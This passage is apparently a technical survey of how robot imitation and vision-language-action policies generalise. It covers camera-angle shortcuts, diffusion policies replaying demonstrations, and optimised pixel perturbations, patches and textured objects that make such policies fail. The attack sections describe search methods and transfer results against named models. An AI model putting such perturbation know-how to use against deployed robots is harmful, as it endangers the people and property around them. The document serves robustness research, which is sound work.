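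They put this into a formula. Let $u$ stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for what should not, such as the camera angle. Mix two sub-datasets in equal parts, assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent inside each, and assume that the two share no values of either. Seeing $v$ then identifies the sub-dataset, which is worth exactly one bit of information about $u$. Dividing by the average entropy of $u$ and $v$ gives a normalised measure of the link:

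$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ inside the two sub-datasets, in bits. If each sub-dataset has one object and one camera angle, $C=0$, the measure is 1, and the angle identifies the object. If each has four equally common objects and four equally common angles, $C=8$ and the measure falls to one third. The angle still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, but this only narrows eight objects down to four, and the policy needs the instruction to choose among them.

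Overlap attacks the link itself. If $C_o$ measures how much the sub-datasets share, from 0 for nothing to 4 for everything, Xing and colleagues give the bound

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-C_o}{C+4-C_o}$$

which reaches zero at full overlap. Their proof holds if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, and the bound can fail if they are not. Suppose both contain the same two objects and the same two angles, but one has 90% of the first object and 90% of the first angle, and the other has the reverse. The bound is zero, yet across the mixture the angle still predicts the object 82% of the time. Collectors therefore need to balance the combinations as well as include them.

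### Crossing the cues

Xing and colleagues tested the argument in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction were the relevant cues, and the camera angle was irrelevant. In training, each of two sets of positions always appeared with its own range of angles. At test time they swapped the pairings. They scored each policy on success and on how far it carried out the task paired with that camera angle in training instead of the one in the instruction.

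The experiment used Diffusion Policy, MiniVLA (a small vision-language-action model) and π0, a larger one pretrained on many robot datasets. Initially, all three relied entirely on the angle and never succeeded. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, led to some successes in all three. The policies stopped following the angle before they could do the task. Greater variety in the bowl's position helped MiniVLA and π0, which read instructions, but not Diffusion Policy, which has no language input.

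More varied training data can also make a policy generalise worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, so that the angle identified the task, MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings of task and angle dropped to zero.

Researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by a left-hand camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed by a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. The researchers then swapped the cameras, and evaluators scored each rollout 1 if the arm clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it followed the instruction. The average score was 0.6, and the success rate was 20%.

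Two changes to the data helped. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, lowered the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75%. Artificially generating each camera's view from the other's pictures lowered the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%. The demonstrations with the third object also added data, which might have helped by itself, but the artificial views added no new demonstrations. With ten trials per condition, the experiment is too small to rank the two remedies. In a separate test with a banana and a watermelon, digitally swapping the objects between scenes cut the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

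The training data alone do not determine whether a policy learns the wrong cue. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, each shown from a very different camera angle. With the camera angles matched to the tasks as in training, π0 succeeded in 70% of rollouts and SmolVLA in 62%. With the angles swapped, π0 went for the wrong bowl position in 99% of rollouts and SmolVLA in none. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language network with a different one was enough to bring back the shortcut of using the camera angle to identify the task.

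Gerigk and colleagues also changed the training. They added a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features, and adjusted the features to make it fail, so that the policy would rely more on the instruction. On the swapped pairings, π0's success rose from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on the familiar ones. For π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs. They chose the method's strength using results on swapped pairings, so it still depends on knowing which cue to swap.

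### What a crossed test can establish

π0 and SmolVLA both had low success on the swapped pairings, 0% and 10%, but they failed in different ways, which the success rates alone don't show. The arm's recorded movements show that π0 could still carry out a task, but selected it by the camera angle. SmolVLA did not select the wrong bowl position, so its failures had some other immediate cause. The camera angle may still have contributed, because the new training method also raised SmolVLA's success on the swapped pairings, from 10% to 73%.

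The swap supports this kind of diagnosis because each element is familiar and only the combination is new. In the real-arm test with the two bags, for example, both bags had appeared in front of both cameras during training. However, the arm had never reached for the snack bag in front of the left-hand camera, and that unfamiliar view could explain some failures that were not caused by shortcuts.

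A policy can also succeed often while following the wrong cue. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that Being-H0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when asked for the red object, which was the upper of two. It failed when asked for the blue object or the bottom one, and often grasped the upper object regardless of the instruction. Testers can check for this weakness by blanking or changing the instruction.

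Each of these tests examined a cue that the researchers already suspected. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen, and Xing and colleagues chose to test camera angle. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which cues policies trained on the whole of Open X-Embodiment rely on. A policy that passes a test that swaps camera angles might still depend on the tablecloth or the arm's starting pose. Ten suspected cues, each with two values, make 1,024 combinations, far too many to test on a real robot.

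Tracing a policy's failures back to its training demonstrations can narrow the search for a wrong cue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that should pull a book from a shelf horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. Tested against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with another book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. The researchers had planted this cue, so the result does not show how well Cupid finds cues that nobody expected. Cupid also needs failures to trace, and tests without stacked books would not have produced this kind of failure.

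## A diffusion policy shown pictures of cats and dogs

Swapping camera angles or backgrounds shows which cue a policy uses to choose among movements it already knows, but not whether it can produce a movement nobody demonstrated. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested this with a robot arm that picks up a cup. The arm nearly always repeated one of its demonstrations, even when they replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

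### From noise to a movement

A diffusion policy predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), for example, it takes the two latest observations, predicts 16 actions, carries out 8 of them, then repeats with new observations. For an arm with six joints, each prediction is 96 numbers.

Training starts from a recorded action sequence $a$. The training program picks a noise level $k$ at random and mixes the sequence with random numbers $z$ from a normal distribution:

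$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,z$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_k$ is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the recording is left. The network receives the noisy sequence, the noise level and the observation $s$, and learns to predict the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-\hat z_\theta(x_k,k,s)\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose one number in the recorded sequence is 0.5, the noise is −1 and $\bar\alpha_k=0.64$. The noisy value is $0.8\times0.5-0.6=-0.2$. If the network correctly predicts the noise as −1, then $(-0.2+0.6)/0.8=0.5$ recovers the original number.

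When the robot is running, there is no recording to recover, so the policy builds a sequence from scratch:

1. It fills the sequence with random numbers.
2. The network estimates the noise in the sequence, given the current observation.
3. The policy subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the lowest noise level.

This often takes 100 repetitions. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method that adds no fresh noise and needs only 10.

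The training loss rewards copying when data are sparse. Two camera images are almost never identical, so each exact observation usually comes with only one recorded sequence. As Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, explain, a large enough network that trains for long enough will then reproduce that sequence. If observation $s_i$ has the single recording $a_i$, the loss is lowest when the network treats every departure from $a_i$ as noise:

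$$\hat z(x_k,k,s_i)=\frac{x_k-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}$$

With this network, any random starting sequence ends up as $a_i$. The formula applies only to observations in the training data, so it takes an experiment to find out what the policy does with a new image.

### Thirty cups

He and colleagues recorded one demonstration of grasping a cup for each of 30 positions, spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the wrist. It succeeded at all 30 training positions.

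They then changed the scene in four ways:

- They placed the cup between training positions.
- They moved it slowly from one training position to another through the empty square.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it at a training position and added distractions, such as a hammer, a roll of tape or different shadows, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

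He et al. suspected that the policy would replay its recordings. If it could instead work out new movements, it should reach between the recorded paths when the cup is between training positions, and do gradually worse as the cup moves away from those positions. The animal pictures should then produce erratic movements.

To detect copying, they compared each path the policy produced, $\tau^{(r)}$, with the closest training path, $\tau^{(1)}$, and the second closest, $\tau^{(2)}$. With $s$ as the average distance between matching points on two paths, the similarity score is

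$$S=1-\frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}$$

If the policy's path is 1 cm from the nearest recording and the two nearest recordings are 10 cm apart, the score is 0.9. A path halfway between the two recordings is 5 cm from each and scores 0.5, and an exact replay scores 1.

In all four tests, the policy almost exactly reproduced a training path. When the cup was between training positions, the policy followed the path for one of the neighbouring positions instead of blending their paths. With distractions, it tended to fall back on the same one or two paths. It followed a training path even when the fixed camera's image was a picture of a cat or a dog.

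The animal pictures are a weak test of generalisation because there is no correct way to reach for a cup in a picture of a cat. The policy presumably still had the wrist camera's real view. Nobody chose the pictures to defeat this particular policy, unlike the pixel changes that Kalra and colleagues search for. Cups placed between training positions are a more informative test, because a correct new movement exists there and the policy did not produce it.

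The score measures copying, not whether the arm grasped the cup. In seven altered scenes with the cup at a training position, the policy chose the right recording in five and a recording for another position in two, yet all seven paths could score close to 1.

Replaying recordings can still produce a respectable success rate. If the training positions form a 10 cm grid and the gripper tolerates a 2 cm error in any direction, a policy that always replays the nearest recording would grasp about 13% of cups placed at random. With a 5 cm grid, it would grasp about 50%. Its success rate would rise with more demonstrations even though it never produced a new movement. Policies also choose again every few actions, so they might join pieces of several recordings into a path that nobody demonstrated.

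### An explicit lookup table

If a diffusion policy mostly retrieves recordings, a much simpler program should be able to do the same. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small image network turns each training frame into a numerical code. Training pulls together the codes of two randomly altered copies of the same frame and pushes apart the codes of different frames. At run time, ALT finds the stored code most similar to that of the current frame and plays the recorded actions that followed the stored frame.

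ALT also succeeded at all the training positions. It took about 0.009 seconds to choose a sequence, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and used 45.5 MB of memory instead of 5.3 GB. The number of denoising steps may explain part of the time difference. ALT's memory use grows with the number of stored frames, while a diffusion policy stays the same size. He and colleagues have not shown that ALT works as well with large datasets.

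ALT also flags an image as unfamiliar if even its best match falls below a set threshold, and the robot then switches to a safe fallback behaviour. With a threshold of 0.75, a version that ignored the arm's position chose the right recording in five of the seven altered scenes and flagged the other two. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged all seven, including the five it had matched correctly. The threshold therefore determines how often the robot stops unnecessarily, and He and colleagues report that it needed careful tuning.

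ALT's success shows only that retrieval is enough for this task. The evidence that the diffusion network itself works by retrieval comes from the replayed paths.

### Is it only this task?

One task with 30 demonstrations is a narrow basis for a claim about diffusion policies in general. In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues added two simulated tasks, Can and Square, with 196 training demonstrations each. The similarity scores averaged 0.88 and 0.82, and the policy's paths averaged 2.0 mm and 4.4 mm from the nearest recording. These figures imply that the two nearest recordings were typically about 2 cm apart. With recordings this close together, a new human demonstration might also score high, so the policy's scores would be easier to interpret if compared with a new demonstration's score.

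The revised paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), compares three kinds of policy on the same data. Diffusion Policy copied recorded movements, while ACT, which learns by regression, blended them but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive pretraining, also blended movements and performed well in those scenes. In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mixture of blending and memorisation. Training on a small dataset therefore does not make every policy copy.

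The revised paper attributes Diffusion Policy's robustness to copying, but the ranking was different on Cowling's arm. ACT worked well in dim light, while the Diffusion Policy models trained on unedited recordings hardly ever started moving. Copying might explain this too. Those recordings start with a pause, and a policy that replays it leaves the arm in its starting position, so it may replay the pause again.

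He et al. recorded only one demonstration per cup position so that each position had only one correct answer. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether having more answers per position would have stopped the copying. Chew Chia et al. tested this with an artificial task in which each observation is a list of 16 numbers, only one of which matters. Each action is also a list of 16 numbers. The correct value for the first can lie in any of four ranges, and the other 15 are random. A policy can therefore match all 16 numbers of a recorded action only by copying it.

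They trained three policies on 1,000 recorded actions each, with 1, 10 or 100 actions per observation. They then drew 1,000 actions from each policy at each tested training observation and measured the distance from each to the nearest recorded action. For all three policies, this distance was often less than 5% of the typical distance between two of the demonstrator's actions. Fresh actions from the demonstrator almost never came that close to a recorded action, so the policies' close matches were not a coincidence.

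Training on more actions per observation changed what the policies copied but didn't stop them copying. The policy trained on one action per observation always used the same one of the four correct ranges, while the policy trained on 100 used all four about equally. At new observations, the one-action policy still gave a single answer, but the further the observation was from the training data, the less closely that answer matched a recorded action. At 58% of new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 draws were valid. The other two policies almost always produced more valid draws than that, partly because their answers were more spread out.

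When the data grew to 100,000 recorded actions, the policy trained on one action per observation almost entirely stopped copying them and matched the demonstrator about as well as the other policies. It had learned the rule that links observations to actions.

That number does not transfer directly to robots. Cowling's 200 demonstrations contain roughly 107,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a camera image can vary in far more ways than a single number does. Chew Chia and colleagues also simulated a robot that unloads boxes from a truck, with 370,000 training examples. When they recorded one plan per observation, ten samples from the policy in one scene all approached the same grasp. When they recorded ten plans per observation for fewer observations, ten samples reached three of the four possible grasps. They do not settle whether large vision-language-action models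 copy in the same way.

### Does copying help?

He and colleagues also argue that copying helps when data are scarce. A diffusion policy often has over 100 million parameters but is trained on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, too few to show how movements should vary between them. Replaying a movement that worked may then be safer than inventing one. Engineers also usually train these policies well past the point where the held-out loss starts to rise, a standard sign of overfitting, and the extra training improves performance.

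They supported this with an experiment that held out a third of the data. The held-out loss was lowest at about step 650, when the policy still could not reproduce even its training movements. They concluded that overfitting is necessary. The experiment shows that step 650 is too early to stop, but the best stopping point could come well before the policy can reproduce all its training movements.

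The held-out loss is misleading here because it penalises small errors very unevenly. Suppose that the network always pulls towards a memorised action $a_i$, but the correct held-out action is $a$. Its squared error in predicting the noise is then

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,(a-a_i)^2$$

If the two actions differ by 0.02, the error is 0.0004 at a medium noise level ($\bar\alpha_k=0.5$) and about 4 at a very low one ($\bar\alpha_k=0.9999$). Always predicting zero noise would give an average error of 1. A difference too small to matter for the gripper's motion can therefore dominate the loss.

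Measurements on trained policies fit this explanation. *Beyond Validation Loss* found that late in training the held-out loss rises most at low noise levels, especially for observations with few similar recordings. Cowling scored 700 saved models from 70 training runs. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved model and then rose by a factor of two to five. Meanwhile, the action error on held-out demonstrations stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. For ACT, whose loss measures action error directly, both measures fell slightly and then levelled off.

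Average action error can fall even as a policy memorises details of its training demonstrations. *Beyond Validation Loss* trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of a simulated threading task and gave them the same new observations and starting noise. Their predictions became more alike early in training and then moved apart, and each policy's actions moved closer to its own training set. The policies first learned what the two sets had in common, then the details of their own demonstrations.

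Late training can also raise the average success rate while lowering the rate from some starting positions. Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time from one starting position and 20% from another, and further training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. The average rises from 45% to 50%, but the chance of at least one success in ten tries, averaged over the two positions, falls from about 95% to 50%. *Beyond Validation Loss* reports this pattern in simulation, where average success kept improving after the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries had begun to fall.

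The paper proposes choosing a model by the whole spread of its action errors on held-out demonstrations. Early models occasionally produce very good actions, while later ones produce decent actions more consistently, and the method balances the two. In a test on a real arm that pushes a T-shaped block, with 680 training demonstrations, the method selected the model saved after 46 of 200 passes through the data. Over five rollouts from each of 20 starting positions, that model beat the final one by 10% in average success and by 20% in the share of positions with at least one success. The samples are small, but they suggest that the most heavily trained model is not always the best.

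Yeganegi and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the idea that copying helps. They replaced most of the network's fixed weights with probability distributions and added a penalty for moving these far from their starting values, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual recordings. This raised success rates on simulated tasks including Can and Square, most on complex tasks and when there were few demonstrations. Their simulated policies received positions as numbers instead of camera images, so the result may not carry over fully to He and colleagues' arm.

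Modelling a range of possible actions may also contribute less to the success of diffusion policies than researchers have assumed. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan et al., 2026) found that a simple two-step regression policy essentially matched policies based on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. A policy that performs well under nominal conditions may therefore be copying, blending or following a learned rule, and its success rate there does not show which. Placing the cup between training positions, and recording both the path and the outcome for each position, helps to distinguish these possibilities.

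## Image perturbations against five imitation algorithms

In a test by He and colleagues, a robot arm kept reaching for a cup after they replaced one of its camera images with a picture of a cat. A far smaller change can stop an arm from doing its task at all if a search has picked that change to cause errors. Kalra and colleagues measured how much such changes harm policies trained with five imitation algorithms. They added the same pattern to every camera image, shifting each pixel by at most about 6% of its full range.

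### The policies and the search

The five algorithms differ mainly in how they represent actions:

- Vanilla behaviour cloning predicts one action and minimises its squared error.
- LSTM-GMM keeps a memory of earlier observations and predicts a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions over actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) learns to score how well an action suits an observation, then searches for the best-scoring action at run time.
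- Diffusion Policy turns random numbers into a short sequence of actions, as in the cup experiment.
- VQ-BeT translates sequences of actions into a small vocabulary of codes, predicts the codes with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and decodes them into movements.

The tasks were Lift, Can and Square, from the Robomimic benchmark that Mandlekar and colleagues introduced. Lift is the easiest, and Square is the hardest because the arm has to fit a nut over a rod. The policies received 84 by 84 pixel images from a front camera and a wrist camera, plus the arm's position. Kalra and colleagues altered only the images.

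For each trained policy, they looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern applied to every image, that most increases the policy's own training loss averaged over the demonstrations. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 16 levels on a 256-level brightness scale ($\varepsilon=16/256$). The loss is the squared error for vanilla behaviour cloning, the error in estimating the noise for Diffusion Policy, and a measure of how poorly the recorded action scores against random alternatives for IBC.

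A higher loss does not always mean a failed task, since the arm may move differently and still lift the cube. The search may also miss the most damaging pattern. The success rate under the pattern it finds is therefore an upper limit on the policy's worst-case success rate.

The three settings differ in how much the tester knows about the target policy. In the white-box setting, the tester knows the policy's parameters and can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel. In the grey-box setting, the tester knows the algorithm and network architecture but not the parameters, and finds the pattern on a separately trained policy of the same type. In the black-box setting, the tester finds the pattern on a policy trained with a different algorithm and applies it to the target without knowing the target's parameters or training data. The black-box experiments were somewhat easier than this definition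 implies, because both the search and the policies used the benchmark's public demonstrations, and all five algorithms used a ResNet-18 image network.

### Success with full access

The table gives success rates without and with the pattern in the white-box setting. Each rate comes from 150 rollouts (50 starting positions for each of three random seeds).

| Algorithm | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
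| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

On Can and Square, every policy that could otherwise do the task nearly always failed when the pattern was present. Policies succeeded more often on Lift, and Kalra and colleagues attribute this to the task's larger margin of error. An arm that grasps the cube slightly off centre can still raise it.

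The Lift figures for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT varied widely across the three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.35, so the results do not show which of the two is more robust.

IBC looks like the exception, and Kalra and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the five algorithms, but only the Lift results test its robustness. On Can and Square, it almost never succeeded even without the pattern. On Lift, its success rate fell by 7 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 5 points on that difference, so the pattern may have had almost no effect.

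Kalra and colleagues offer two explanations for IBC's result on Lift and label both as conjecture or belief. One is that randomness in how IBC selects actions protects it. Diffusion Policy also uses randomness to select actions, but it lost half its successes on the same task. The other is that IBC's training, which compares the recorded action with many random alternatives, gives it some redundancy against a fixed pattern. They did not test this, for example by changing the number of alternatives.

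The search may also have been weak against IBC. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) tested published Diffusion Policy models with a budget of 0.03, about half that of Kalra and colleagues, and 50 rollouts per condition. On Lift, a new pattern was computed for each image. When the search aimed only to raise the policy's loss, the policy still succeeded in 62% of rollouts. When the search aimed to push the policy towards one particular wrong action, with the same budget, success fell to 2%. Kalra and colleagues' search also aims only to raise the loss, so a policy that withstands it may still fail under another search.

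### Transfer between algorithms

Kalra and colleagues then applied each pattern to policies other than the one it came from. They used 60 rollouts for each grey-box combination and 90 for each black-box one, with random noise within the same limits as a control. The next table shows success under random noise, followed by average success under the patterns found on the four other algorithms. It leaves out IBC, which cannot do two of the tasks.

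| Target policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.02 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.38 |

Patterns transferred poorly between algorithms on Lift and much better on the two harder tasks, Can and Square. VQ-BeT and LSTM-GMM lost the largest share of their successes on Square, while Diffusion Policy and vanilla behaviour cloning lost more on Can. Other algorithms' patterns hardly affected Diffusion Policy on Square. Kalra and colleagues' description of the effect as growing from Lift to Can to Square is therefore only partly true.

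Comparison with random noise matters because harder tasks have lower success rates even without an attack. Kalra and colleagues report that the perturbation found on vanilla behaviour cloning left VQ-BeT with a success rate of 0.99 on Lift, 0.91 on Can and 0.47 on Square. But under random noise, VQ-BeT's success rate also fell from 0.93 on Can to 0.68 on Square, which accounts for more than half of the drop between those two tasks under the perturbation.

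The largest transfer effect on Lift was an 88% reduction, when a pattern found on IBC lowered LSTM-GMM from 0.95 to 0.11. Random noise alone lowered LSTM-GMM to 0.41.

The patterns found on Diffusion Policy transferred best. On Can, they reduced vanilla behaviour cloning to 0.01, LSTM-GMM to 0.11 and VQ-BeT to 0.50. They also reduced separately trained Diffusion Policy models to 0.00 on Can and 0.12 on Square, but only to 0.97 on Lift, compared with 0.47 in the white-box attack. Unlike the damage on Can, the damage on Lift was therefore mostly specific to the network on which the patterns were found.

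It is still unclear why patterns transfer between policies. Kalra and colleagues list shared visual features, similar architectures, similar loss functions and similar behaviour on the task as possible reasons, and leave choosing between them to future work. Chen and colleagues measured how far the image network's output moved on 1,000 training images. Successful patterns moved it much further than random noise or unsuccessful patterns did. This suggests that the disturbance enters Diffusion Policy through the image network, but it does not explain why a different policy responds to the same pattern.

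Perturbations transfer less easily between policies that have less in common. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), an adversarial patch (a pattern that covers only part of the image) designed against OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, cut the model's average success in the LIBERO simulator to 0.5%. The same paper found transfer to π0 substantially harder and notes that π0 differs in architecture, training data and how it produces actions. Kalra and colleagues' policies shared their training data and type of image network. Training the target policy on different demonstrations while keeping the image network the same would help to separate their effects.

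### What random noise leaves intact

On Can, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 99% of the transfer runs with random noise and in none of the white-box rollouts with the optimised pattern. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own tests on Can, where the success rate was 0.92 on clean images, 0.88 with random noise, and 0.08 or 0.10 with a single fixed pattern, depending on the search objective.

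The random noise and the optimised pattern have the same maximum size but not quite the same strength. Kalra and colleagues drew each noise value uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) change of about $0.58\varepsilon$, whereas an optimised pattern can change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. A stricter control would shift each pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, or shuffle the optimised pattern's pixels. The difference in strength is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.99 to 0.00, but it could matter where the gap is smaller.

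LSTM-GMM's success rate on Lift fell from 0.95 to 0.41 under random noise. The result varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Real cameras also produce noise, though usually much less than this, so failure under random noise is more relevant to ordinary use than failure under an optimised perturbation.

Work from 2026 extends the contrast to a larger model and to physical objects. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, tested π0.5 in LIBERO with full access to the model, computing a new perturbation each time the policy planned. At 3/255, about a fifth of Kalra and colleagues' budget, the success rate on the main task fell by 98 percentage points, while random noise of the same maximum size caused no drop. At 1/255 it fell by 38 points on the main task and by at most 5 on two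 others. Pan, Guo and colleagues warn against equating these perturbations with blur, compression or changes in lighting. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, optimised the surface texture of a solid object to work from many viewpoints of a moving wrist camera. In simulation it made the gripper miss its target in 69% of episodes, against 61% for a flat patch. On a real Fetch robot, objects with printed textures caused failure in 60% to 77% of trials, with 30 trials per setting. But their policy learned by reinforcement learning, so the result shows that such objects can work on a real robot, not how often an imitation policy would fail.

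### Fragile features or useful ones

The contrast with random noise may mean that the policy relies on fragile features. It may find the can by faint textures or edge patterns that a person would ignore and that a tiny coordinated change can overwrite. If so, the policy may also generalise poorly, because a new lamp or a different camera might disturb the same details.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, accept that the features are fragile but argue that they can also be truly predictive. For a classifier with labels $y=\pm1$, they define a feature $f$ as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful but not robust if it agrees with the label on average, and an allowed change can reverse that agreement:

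$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

Suppose that 1,000 particular pixels are brighter by 0.01 on average in images of one class and darker by 0.01 in the other. The difference is too small to notice, but the average over those pixels separates the classes well. Random noise of up to 0.0625 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves that average by only about 0.001, so the cue survives. Shifting all 1,000 pixels by 0.0625 towards the other class moves the average by the full 0.0625 and reverses the cue. A policy that uses such a cue would do well on clean and noisy images but fail under the optimised pattern.

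To check that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the labels were wrong, so that a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must have contained information that also holds for new, unaltered pictures.

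This could also explain why the perturbations transfer between policies. Policies that learn from similar data may pick up the same fragile features, so a pattern that reverses those features in one policy also reverses them in another. On this reading, Diffusion Policy's 0% success on Can under the perturbation is compatible with its 97% under nominal conditions, and the features that the pattern reverses may partly explain the 97%.

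The argument is weaker for the kind of pattern Kalra and colleagues used. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the relabelling experiment on a ten-class set of larger photographs. Training on alterations made separately for each image gave 74.5% accuracy on normal test images, while training on universal patterns gave only 23.2%, so universal patterns contain some predictive information, but much less than per-image alterations. They also transferred less well between networks.

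Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful fragile features are even when they predict the label. They trained networks on images containing only those features, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without labels. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31% of what the same method achieved on the original images, compared with 79% for robust features. They conclude that fragile features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training. Behaviour cloning trains on recorded actions much as a classifier trains on labels, so such shortcuts could well affect it.

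Some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*) distinguish these from the rest by checking whether the change to the image also affects four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If it does, they infer that the change altered features of the data, and if not, they call it a bug of the one network. When changes were limited to 3/255 on CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful examples had almost no effect on the other networks. At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. They describe the two types as ends of a continuum.

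By this test, the Diffusion Policy pattern on Lift looks mostly like a bug, because separately trained models still succeeded 97% of the time with it applied. The pattern on Can looks more like a change to shared features. But task success is a crude measure here, because the Lift pattern may have altered the other models' actions without making them drop the cube. Comparing their predicted actions with and without the pattern would show whether it did.

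Even a feature that several policies share may be predictive only within the demonstrations they were all trained on. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, the camera angles predicted the task perfectly until they were swapped. A more direct test, which Kalra and colleagues did not run, would repeat the relabelling experiment with a robot policy. Researchers would alter the images so that a trained policy predicts a movement from a different demonstration, label them with that movement, train a new policy on them and run it on clean images. Success above chance would show that the alterations contain information a policy can use to do the task.

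Attempts to train the sensitivity away give the second reading some support. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained driving policies on a human driver's recordings while perturbing the images to raise the loss, then counted how often the car left the road in closed-loop simulation. With larger perturbations in training, no policy drove safely even in the summer and winter conditions it had trained on. Across this task and two others, normal performance fell by about ten times as much as robustness improved, which fits an earlier finding in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021). If the fragile features were useless, removing them should have done little harm to normal performance. The drop may also reflect how hard this training is, since a larger network and a vision transformer coped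 better with it.

Lechner and colleagues also ran the cars in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. None of the policies trained on perturbed images could handle them, even though these policies resisted small pixel changes. Performance on autumn roads therefore has to be tested directly.

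## Changed tasks for vision-language-action models

Kalra and colleagues altered pixels but left the scene, the task and the correct action unchanged. Other tests make obvious changes, such as moving the bottle or the camera, or asking for a different object. Researchers have run many of these tests on vision-language-action models in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark in which Xing and colleagues swapped camera angles. Many of these models succeed in more than 95% of standard LIBERO rollouts but often fail when the scene or the instruction changes.

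### Test tasks that repeat the training tasks

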